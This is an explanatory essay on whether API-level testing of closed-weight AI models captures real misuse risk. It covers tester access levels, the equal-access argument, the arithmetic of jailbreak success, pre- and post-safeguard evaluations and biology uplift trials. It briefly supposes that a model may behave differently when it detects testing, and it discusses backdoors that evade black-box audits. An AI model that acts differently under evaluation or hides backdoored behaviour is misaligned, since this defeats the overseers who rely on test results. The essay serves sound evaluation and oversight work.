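# Does API-level testing measure the risk that matters for closed-weight AI models?

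## Closed models, their testers and the access testers get

A closed-weight AI model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on servers that its developer controls. Outsiders can only send it queries, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send queries and receive answers. Nonprofits, companies and government institutes test such models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They usually rely on API-level testing, which uses only queries and answers. Researchers disagree about how much of the risk from a closed model this testing can measure.

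A developer about to release a model might give an outside team an API key and one week to test it. The team finds no dangerous capability and writes a short summary, which the developer cites in support of the release. The team has learned that its own methods failed to draw out such a capability in five working days on the version it received. It has not learned whether a patient criminal with a paid account would also fail, and a thief with a copy of the weights would have a different kind of access from either. A reader of the summary also may not know whether the team tested the product that customers get or a special version with some protections off.

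Developers cite outside testers in this way. Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and added that external testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had produced consistent findings. From that sentence alone, a reader can't tell which version METR queried or for how long.

### The working vocabulary

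Unlike a closed model, an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss is one that anyone can download, run, inspect and alter. With a closed model, the developer can put safeguards between the user and harmful help: training that makes the model refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans.

Safeguards can hide much of a model's behaviour from a tester. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Someone who probed those topics from an ordinary account could therefore have been testing Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. A small group of approved organisations had access to the same underlying model as Fable 5, under the name Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas. In November, Anthropic again offered one model under two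 names with different levels of protection, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A helpful-only version of a model answers any request, even a harmful one. Developers make it by changing the final stage of training. It is useful to testers because a refusal leaves open whether the model could have answered, and a helpful-only version does not refuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its use in testing GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI asked a panel of experts to devise biological scenarios, try them on a helpful-only version, and score how much it would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves.

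Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give. A model that fails a hacking task at the first prompt may succeed with a better prompt, a set of software tools and fifty attempts. Fine-tuning goes further by training a finished model on chosen examples, which changes its weights. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious person could make it. It asked outside assessors to review that work rather than repeat it, reasoning that few organisations outside the major AI laboratories have the infrastructure to do such fine-tuning.

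A threat model is a stated account of who might cause harm, with what access, skill and resources. In its report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises testers of a model with limited distribution to think mainly about sophisticated adversaries willing to invest serious effort. For a widely available model, testers must also consider what unskilled users could achieve by persistence. A test result that is reassuring about persistent unskilled users can be weak evidence about sophisticated adversaries.

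### Black-box, grey-box and white-box

"API access" covers a wide range of arrangements. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by separating access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed.

With black-box access, a tester can query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, or the ability to fine-tune the model on the tester's own data. It may include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). With them, a tester can calculate the chance of a particular answer from a single pass, while a black-box tester would have to repeat the query thousands of times and count the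 answers. White-box access gives the tester the full internals, including the activations (the signals inside the model as it processes a query) and the gradients (how small changes would alter its output). A white-box tester can also fine-tune the model toward any mathematical objective.

Charnock and colleagues then combine the three aspects into access levels, each of which includes the one before.

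| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chains of thought, and filters on or off | System prompt, outline of training topics, safeguards and their performance, brief assertions about internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates; models of low systemic risk |
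| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Also inference settings and detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning, the filters themselves | Also detailed training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability; releases that hinge on the result |

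The first row matters most for the argument over API-level testing. The black-box class includes helpful-only versions and switched-off filters, neither of which an ordinary customer can get. Charnock and colleagues put testers who have only the commercial product in a separate class, "no external access before deployment", and warn that safeguards there can obscure what the model can do. So two teams may both report API-level tests even though one faced the full set of safeguards and the other almost none.

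A tester's API access can differ greatly from a customer's. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, along with the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding software and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Under the three-part scheme, this is still black-box access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an API can also provide some grey-box and white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Knowing that testers used an API is therefore not enough to know what access the developer gave them.

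The labels are also not yet used consistently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the same three levels but places raw chains of thought and system prompts at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues place both at AL1. A claim that a team had "AL1 access" should therefore come with a list of what the team could access.

### What testers have received

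Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers give assessors more access, they do so under private contracts and have considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessors may publish.

OpenAI's stated policy fits that description. By default it gives assessors models that are intended for public release or ready for production, and it provides helpful-only versions or non-public information when an evaluation requires them. The organisations that tested GPT-5 for cybersecurity and biological risks did so both with and without safety mitigations, so some testers have had the deeper form of black-box access. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol went through such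 a review.

There is a reasonable case for limiting testers' access. Hurel and colleagues list theft of the model, leaked credentials and accidental exposure among the risks of outside access, and the Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum also thinks the version of the model provided should depend on the test. A model with limited safety training may help testers measure underlying capability, but the safeguards should be on when they are what is being tested. This approach is sensible, but it leaves the developer to decide what is necessary.

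Outside testers have been shorter of time than of access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, about four weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, and for Sonnet 4.5 Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had slightly less. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks a team can run existing benchmarks and basic attacks, but will often find only the obvious weaknesses. It usually cannot design new tests, build software suited to the model or rerun tests that went wrong. A longer window can delay a release, however, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the tested version is not the one released.

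Some testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that by July 2026 they were getting days for testing where they had once had weeks. Researchers often shared a single rate-limited API endpoint with other testers and soon hit the limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the problem to access being voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side." A developer can also exclude a tester altogether. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described the first time that the UK institute had no part in pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model.

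In the autumn, two companies also gave outside testers more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already gone well beyond release candidates, each giving METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a programme that places staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company.

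The terms of OpenAI's programme are narrower than that description might suggest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) provides for six people over four months, with "scoped rules of access". *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, describes six weeks on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides on any request for more, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce wrote that the arrangement is not comparable to the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one critic noted that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist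 yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation.

In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Goodfire's researchers will now analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, though their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff. But OpenAI's first assessments concern how models behave in training and internal use. They do not give biosecurity or cybersecurity teams more time with the next release, and those teams may still get only a week of API access.

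### Why more testers may not find more

One way to address a single team's limits is to bring in several teams. The Frontier Model Forum points out that confidence should rise when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. This is right if the methods really can differ, but teams with the same kind of access can use only the methods it permits, so they all share its limits.

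The effect of some access limits can be calculated. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that n attempts all miss it is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. One team with 3,000 queries would miss it about 74 per cent of the time, while five teams with 3,000 queries each would all miss it about 22 per cent of the time. If the five teams shared one endpoint capped at 3,000 queries in total, the chance would again be about 74 per cent, and their five reports of "nothing found" would together provide about as much evidence as a single team's report.

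Other limits remain however many teams test the model. If the dangerous answer appears only after fine-tuning, and no team can fine-tune, neither one team nor fifty can find it. The same holds if every team queries a public interface that passes the sensitive questions to a weaker model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, which is very hard to find with black-box access even for a tester who has the full training data. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues more broadly for looking inside the model.

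Timing can also limit what testers find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outside teams often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Even skilled teams would all miss a fault that was visible halfway through training but later became hard to detect. Agreement among such teams is good evidence about what their kind of access can reveal, but much weaker evidence about what the model can do for someone with more access. How much this matters depends largely on whether the people likely to misuse a closed model have more access than the testers did.

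## The argument that attackers face the same limits as testers

The equal-access argument is that attackers have no more access to a closed model than testers with an API key do. A criminal who wants to misuse the model must open an account, write prompts and get past the refusals and filters, and a tester must do much the same. If skilled testers can't get anything dangerous out of the model this way, a criminal probably can't either. The argument has four premises, and someone can accept one while rejecting another.

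1. Interface: attackers reach the model through the same interface as testers and face the same safeguards.
2. Effort: testers draw out at least as much as attackers would.
3. Routes: no other route to the model matters much.
4. Time: all of this stays true for as long as anyone relies on the result.

If all four hold, the best performance that testers find is an upper limit on what attackers can get.

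### The argument in symbols

Let K(a, e, t) be the highest harm-relevant performance that someone with access a and effort e can get from a model at time t. Performance could be any score that tracks potential harm, such as the share of a cyberattack's steps that the model completes. Access includes any safeguards that restrict what the person can do with the model. Effort includes skill, money, working hours and the number of queries. Time matters because people keep discovering better ways to use a model.

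Write a₀, e₀ and t₀ for the access, effort and date of the test. The argument succeeds if, for every real attacker and at every moment while someone relies on the result,

K(a, e, t) ≤ K(a₀, e₀, t₀).

The interface, effort and time premises lead from the left side to the right by replacing one variable at a time. The routes premise limits who counts as a "real attacker".

| Premise | What it secures | What would make it false |
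|---|---|---|
| Interface | Access: K(a, e, t) ≤ K(a₀, e, t) | Customers can fine-tune the model, but the testers could not |
| Effort | Effort: K(a₀, e, t) ≤ K(a₀, e₀, t) | A patient group keeps trying for a year, after a test that lasted a week |
| Time | Date: K(a₀, e₀, t) ≤ K(a₀, e₀, t₀) | Someone publishes a better technique after the test |
| Routes | The word "every": people with other kinds of access add too little risk to matter | A thief copies the weights |

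The argument's name is slightly misleading, because the inequality requires testers to have at least as much access as attackers, not the same access. Suppose testers spend a week with a helpful-only version and score 60 out of 100 on a dangerous task. Criminals then spend six months on the public interface, with every safeguard on, and score 35. The effort premise is false here, since the criminals worked much longer. But 60 is still a valid ceiling for them, because the testers' extra access more than made up for the shorter time. If the testers had spent their week on the public interface, they might have scored 20 and reported a ceiling that the criminals later exceeded. Equal access leaves no margin for an attacker who is more patient or more skilled. If a thief could fine-tune a stolen copy to score 80, neither test would have given a valid ceiling.

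It is not always clear whether a tester or a customer has more access. A tester with a helpful-only version may be unable to fine-tune it, while a customer may be able to fine-tune the ordinary version with the filters still on. Defending the interface premise in such a case requires an experiment to find out which kind of access draws out more of the model's capabilities.

There is also a gap between the score testers record and K. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task shows a system can do at least that much. A failure shows much less, since the testers may have missed a prompt that would have worked. OpenAI, too, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound. So the effort premise has to cover the testers' ingenuity and luck as well as their hours. A positive result needs far less support, because if testers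 can get dangerous help through the public interface, customers can too, at least until the developer fixes the problem.

### Reasons to test through the API

The main argument for API-level testing is that a test should match the threat model. To measure how much help a would-be poisoner can get from a chatbot, a tester should ask it for that help with the filters on.

An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, makes a similar argument. It argues that guardrails (safeguards) are the fairest basis for judging a model, because developers can test and improve them between releases, and because nobody can observe the model giving terrorists extra help until the guardrails have failed. This is a good basis for comparing products. But guardrails restrain only the people who have to go through them, so the argument assumes that nobody reaches a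 closed model another way. The article also questions whether a developer should release a model with dangerous latent capability and weak guardrails. A developer can apply that advice only if it knows the model's latent capability, which a test with the guardrails on may not reveal.

Testing with deeper access can also overstate what a customer could do. A model fine-tuned to stop refusing requests may write working attack code that nobody could get from the public product. A developer that looked only at the fine-tuned model's score might withhold a useful model or restrict it heavily. This is a real drawback, but the score is still valid as an upper limit on what customers could do. An estimate that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

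There is also the risk of leaks. Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, propose giving outside researchers "minimally sufficient access" through an API, meaning the least they need for their work. That minimum depends on the work, and they set out to establish what access each kind of safety research needs. RUSI (2026), the defence think tank that published the report by Hurel and colleagues, offers a matrix of access types, risks and controls to help with such decisions, but acknowledges that the list is incomplete.

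The leak argument is a reason to give testers less access, but it doesn't show that a test with less access measures the risk. It is also hard to reconcile with the routes premise, which leaves out attackers who steal the model. A developer that withholds deeper access because someone might steal the model through a tester has accepted that theft is a serious possibility.

Finally, API-level tests are easier to repeat than tests that fine-tune a model afresh for each dangerous task, which take more work and computing power. Developers now release models often, and OpenAI has argued that this calls for evaluations that can keep pace, with occasional slower and deeper studies to check them. A test that a team can rerun within days gives some support to the time premise, because the developer can replace an old result after changing the model or its safeguards.

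### Who makes the argument

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the fullest account of this argument. It describes "human-bounding elicitation", in which a red team (people who attack a system in order to test it) stands in for the human attackers. If the red team is more capable than those attackers, its results are an upper bound on what they could get from the model. In the post's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The contractors can't match the whole open-source community, but they can read the methods it publishes, just as a terrorist can.

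Redwood Research attaches conditions to this. The deployment has to stay fixed during the assessment, and the developer has to repeat the tests as methods improve. The software also has to remain secure on the developer's servers, so that the developer can respond if the model becomes more dangerous. These conditions are close to the premises about time and routes. Redwood Research also doesn't limit the red team to queries, because the team has to stand in for attackers who might fine-tune the model as well as those who only prompt it.

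The example is convincing largely because its attackers are weak. A hundred contractors may well outperform a few isolated extremists, but it is much less clear that they would outperform a state intelligence service. The comparison also gives little reason to trust tests by an outside team that had one week. Redwood Research separately considers the danger that a model causes harm without any human attacker, which can't be assessed by comparing two groups of people.

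OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling models that could cause severe harm, includes a rule that resembles part of the equal-access argument. The company says it tries to estimate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could extract. It adjusts the tests to "the level of expected access", for example by fine-tuning a model if it will release the weights. This implies that a model kept behind an API may not need fine-tuning tests. OpenAI must reassess the model if a later change, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing the weights, means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

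However, OpenAI's capability tests go beyond what customers get. They use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks) and a version that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI then assesses the safeguards separately. To show that malicious users can't cause severe harm, it may argue that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals), that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

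Separating the two assessments helps when someone gets past the safeguards, because OpenAI already has an estimate of what an attacker would then gain. The testers are less restricted by refusals than customers are, but they may have no greater access to fine-tuning.

The weak point in OpenAI's rule is the word "expected". A developer chooses whether to publish weights, so it can plan its tests around that choice, but it doesn't choose whether someone steals them. OpenAI relies on security controls to deal with theft, and it requires stronger controls for a model that reaches its "High" threshold of capability. But capability tests help decide whether a model has reached that threshold. If a model stays below it only because nobody fine-tuned it, OpenAI may not require the stronger controls. The weights would then be easier to steal, and a thief could do the fine-tuning. OpenAI has some protection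 against this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

The *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI had apparently not replaced it by early December 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian and European legal requirements, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026). By August, however, OpenAI had written in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI no longer thought the *Preparedness Framework* fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI still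 applied the framework's "Critical" threshold to the cyber capabilities of a new model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

These newer documents make it harder to attribute the routes premise to OpenAI. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a model's development, storage and use as possible sources of severe harm. In August, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately, and only external deployment involves the public interface.

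Other developers' policies don't seem to contain the full argument either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full capability elicitation as a common element, meaning that developers intend to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. That aim is different from finding out what an ordinary customer can get the model to do, and often more demanding.

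### What an evaluation is for

Safety researchers have also argued online over whether a proper evaluation has to include fine-tuning. One participant called fine-tuning on similar tasks a standard way to measure a model's maximum capability, and suspected that anyone who left it out did not really want to find that maximum. Another doubted how much such a test would show about the original model, since training on a billion tokens of virology papers would probably raise a model's score on a virology test a great deal.

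The reply was that whether testers need to fine-tune depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. To judge how safe a closed model is behind its API, testers need to fine-tune only if the API offers it, and they should do so through that service, with its protections in place. To judge how dangerous stolen or published weights would be, testers have to fine-tune, because anyone who held the weights could do so.

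This conditional version is easier to defend than the equal-access argument as a whole because it doesn't assume that theft is unlikely. The evaluator only has to say whether the test is about theft and choose the method accordingly. This also partly answers the virology example. A large gain from fine-tuning may reveal little about what a customer could get from the original model, but it is relevant to a thief who could collect the same papers. The score doesn't show whether the model would help the thief much more than reading the papers would.

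### A strong claim and a modest one

People who discuss API-level testing may be making either of two claims. The strong claim, that API-level tests measure the whole risk from a closed model, requires the inequality to hold for every real attacker. The modest claim, that they measure the risk from public use, requires it to hold only for attackers who use the public interface.

The strong claim is mostly a reconstruction, since nobody appears to have published a full defence of all four premises. OpenAI fits its elicitation to expected access but handles theft separately, and Redwood Research makes security an explicit condition. Participants in the online discussion also treat theft as a separate case. The claim is still worth examining because it is easy to assume without noticing. For example, when a developer reports that outside testers found nothing dangerous, a reader may conclude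 that the model poses little danger, although nobody has given a reason to ignore thieves or insiders.

The modest claim does not depend on the routes premise. Evidence that a thief could fine-tune stolen weights into something dangerous would refute the strong claim but not the modest one. A critic could refute the modest claim only by showing that ordinary users can get more from the model than the testers did, through better access, greater effort or techniques that appeared later. Some of the disagreement over API-level testing therefore arises because critics attack the strong claim while defenders have only the modest one in mind.

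The modest claim still depends on the premises about interface, effort and time, and how easily it meets them varies with the version that the testers received. Testers who query a helpful-only version don't have to assume that the safeguards will hold, so their result is more likely to be a true ceiling on public misuse, though it may be far too high. Testers who use the public interface measure the model and its safeguards together, which is closer to what a customer experiences, but their result may no longer hold once someone discovers a new jailbreak. A participant in the online discussion suggested that developers publish two scores, one with a secure API's protections in place and one measured as though the weights had been stolen. The second score would require fine-tuning and access to the model's internals, which most outside testers of closed models don't have.

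## Whether testers and malicious users really work under the same conditions

When a tester asks a closed model for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure and gets nothing useful, the model may not know the answer, it may know and refuse, or a filter may have blocked the reply. The tester can't always tell which from the output alone. The difference matters for the equal-access argument because people keep finding prompts that get around refusals, while no prompt can draw out knowledge a model doesn't have.

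### Refusal and inability

Let c be the share of dangerous tasks in a given set that the model could complete without safeguards, and s the share of requests that get past the safeguards. If the two are independent, a tester on the public interface will record a success rate of about c × s. A score of 5 per cent could therefore come from a weak model whose safeguards do nothing (c = 5 per cent, s = 100 per cent) or a strong model with good safeguards (c = 50 per cent, s = 10 per cent). If somebody publishes a jailbreak that always works, the strong model's score will rise to 50 per cent, while the weak model's will stay at 5 per cent.

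Testers can partly tell whether a model failed a task because it refused or because it lacked the ability. They can count open refusals, and Charnock and colleagues note that the raw chain of thought can help make this distinction. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may also explain a failure.

Vague or wrong answers are harder to interpret than refusals. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) suggests that plausible but misleading answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. If a developer did this, a tester on the public interface could mistake a deliberately wrong answer for ignorance. Scores can be ambiguous too. On one virology benchmark, the same researchers gave refusals zero points when they tested models without human users, so a low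 score could reflect either refusal or inability.

### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, propose that companies test models both before and after applying safeguards and report both results. The first test uses a model that refuses nothing, usually a helpful-only version with the filters off, to estimate what an attacker could get by defeating every protection. The second uses the protected product to estimate what an attacker could get from it. Either estimate can be too low, as with any elicitation result.

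To show why both results matter, Bowen and colleagues compared four then-current models. Without helpful-only versions, they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They then used GPT-4o to turn such questions into more openly dangerous requests, kept the 39 that a filter model classified as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

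OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 10 to 15 per cent of the dangerous requests, so a tester who looked only at compliance would have rated them about equally safe. But on the multiple-choice questions, o1 scored 70 to 75 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55 per cent. If a developer treated any score above 60 per cent as dangerous, it could offer o1 through an API only while the safeguards held, and it would have to protect the weights and keep looking for new jailbreaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might be safe even with its weights published. GPT-4o had about the same knowledge as o1 but complied with half of the dangerous requests, so under this rule it would need stronger safeguards before any release.

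These numbers are illustrative. All four models would pass if the limit were 80 per cent, and a multiple-choice chemistry score is a crude measure of what someone could do with a model.

By early 2025, few companies had reported test results for their models both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI did so for o1. Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and said that refusals were more frequent but gave no rate. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models for weapons-related risks, but did not define the term or report results for the protected version. Meta's single sentence on such risks from Llama 3.1 did not make clear which version it tested, and DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of tests with or without safeguards. Outside evaluators mostly tested protected models, possibly because they had access to nothing else. Some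 have since received more access. For example, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

If a model can't do anything dangerous with its safeguards off, its refusals hardly matter, so it is reasonable to ask why a developer needs both tests. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing the refusals helps a developer prepare for later, more capable models. That is a good reason to test the refusals, but it concerns future models more than the current one. A team that can run only one test will usually learn more about the current model's worst case from the test before safeguards, because that result doesn't depend on the safeguards working.

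### How the conditions compare

Testers and attackers also differ in their time, numbers and freedom to act.

| Condition | Outside testers | Malicious customers |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Sometimes off, sometimes the same as for customers | On |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer has agreed to the harmful requests | The developer may notice and close the account |
| The model's reasoning | Sometimes the raw chain of thought | Usually no raw chain of thought |
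| Help from the developer | Sometimes instructions, system prompts and answers to questions | None beyond what is public |
| Time | Often days or a few weeks | Months or years if they persist |
| Queries | Usage caps, sometimes shared between teams | Caps on each account, but many possible accounts |
| People | A small team, often with relevant expertise | An unknown number, with very mixed skill |
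| Laboratory work | Safe substitutes, under legal and ethical limits | No respect for those limits, but a need for materials and secrecy |
| Other models | Often one model at a time | Any combination they can get |

Testers usually have better access and information than attackers, but attackers have more time and may far outnumber them. The interface premise is therefore easier to defend than the effort premise.

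Testers and malicious users can still face different conditions. A developer may give approved customers looser safeguards or let customers fine-tune the model, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues point out that the surrounding tools and instructions can also change the same model's performance a lot. If the public app can search the web and run code, testing the bare model through an API may underestimate the most that a malicious user could do.

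Attackers can also use more than one model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that an attacker can gain by combining a closed model with open-weight ones. Zhang and colleagues let their participants use several companies' models because most earlier studies had measured only one. Testing each model separately may miss what someone could do with all of them.

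Limits on laboratory work can make a test understate or overstate the risk. Testers can't build a biological weapon to find out whether a model's advice works, so they grade written plans or give people a safer task. An attacker could go further, but would also have to buy materials, set up a laboratory and avoid attention, and a safe test usually leaves out those obstacles.

### Why many people find what one team misses

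Suppose a jailbreak attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independently of other attempts. A team that makes 200 attempts has a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. About four times out of five, it will report that the safeguards held. If users make 20,000 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. On average, 20 attempts will succeed, even if no user is more skilled than the testers.

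By the same arithmetic, if the true success rate were 1.5 per cent, a team would still see 200 failures in a row about one time in 20. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, it would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

Real attempts are not independent of each other. If a team tries 200 wordings of five ideas, it has tested little more than five ideas. A crowd of people with different languages, jobs and habits probably repeats itself less, although many will copy jailbreaks they find online.

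Bans help most against individuals. If each failed attempt carries a 5 per cent chance of a permanent ban, someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt has only about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding before being banned. With 100 such people, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 per cent. That success does no harm if the person is a hobbyist who tells nobody, but if they publish the method, people who would have failed alone can use it until the developer blocks it.

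Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a goal that addresses this advantage. Anthropic runs bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, and it plans to improve its internal red team until the team finds potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in those programmes combined. A red team that met this standard would be much better evidence for the effort premise than an outside team with a week of access. But it would still have to match criminals who never join a bug-bounty programme, and the policy's July 2026 version presents the standard only as a goal.

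How much effort testers need also depends on which attackers they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares how twelve developers' safety policies describe attackers. The coding company Magic specified an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million of computing power. Other developers wrote only of "terrorists" or "well-resourced" actors, and several described no attacker. Yet OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft say they aim to match the effort or resources of realistic attackers.

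Without a description of the attacker, nobody can check whether testers worked under the same conditions. Zhang asks, for example, whether testers should count success within 5 attempts or within 100. If a model completes a task 1 per cent of the time, its success rate is about 5 per cent within 5 attempts and about 63 per cent within 100.

### Trials with human participants

In a human uplift trial, researchers assign some participants to do a task with a model and others to do it without the model, then compare their results to measure how much the model helps. This design is the closest to the threat of public misuse because it tests whether people can get useful help from the model and act on it.

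Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

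The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

This doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming completion rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The results therefore fit anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial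 benefit, but make a very large benefit unlikely.

The models in this trial had no safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen for dangerous content, so participants had freer access than ordinary customers. But switching off the classifiers does not remove the refusals trained into a model, so the trial did not test the models without any safeguards. Still, the lack of filters makes blocked answers a less likely explanation for the participants' poor results.

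The effort premise is harder to support with this trial. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. They could not study the tasks outside their sessions. A determined attacker might work longer and learn to use the models better. The equal-access argument also depends on an upper limit for what the most successful attacker could do, but the trial compares groups of novices. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

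Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks, with the models' safeguards on. They gave 57 novices problems that took up to 13 hours, and compared work done with AI to work done with only the internet. AI made accuracy about three and a half times as high, raising it from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times greater accuracy is an odds ratio, not a ratio of these percentages. On most of the benchmarks where the two were compared, the best model alone did better than the novices who used AI, which suggests that a more skilled user could have got more from the same models.

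In the same study, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use. That may be too strong. Several of the tasks were standard benchmark questions, which Bowen and colleagues had found models rarely refuse, so the participants may have met few safeguards. Even so, the study shows that novices can get much useful biological knowledge from the public product despite its refusals.

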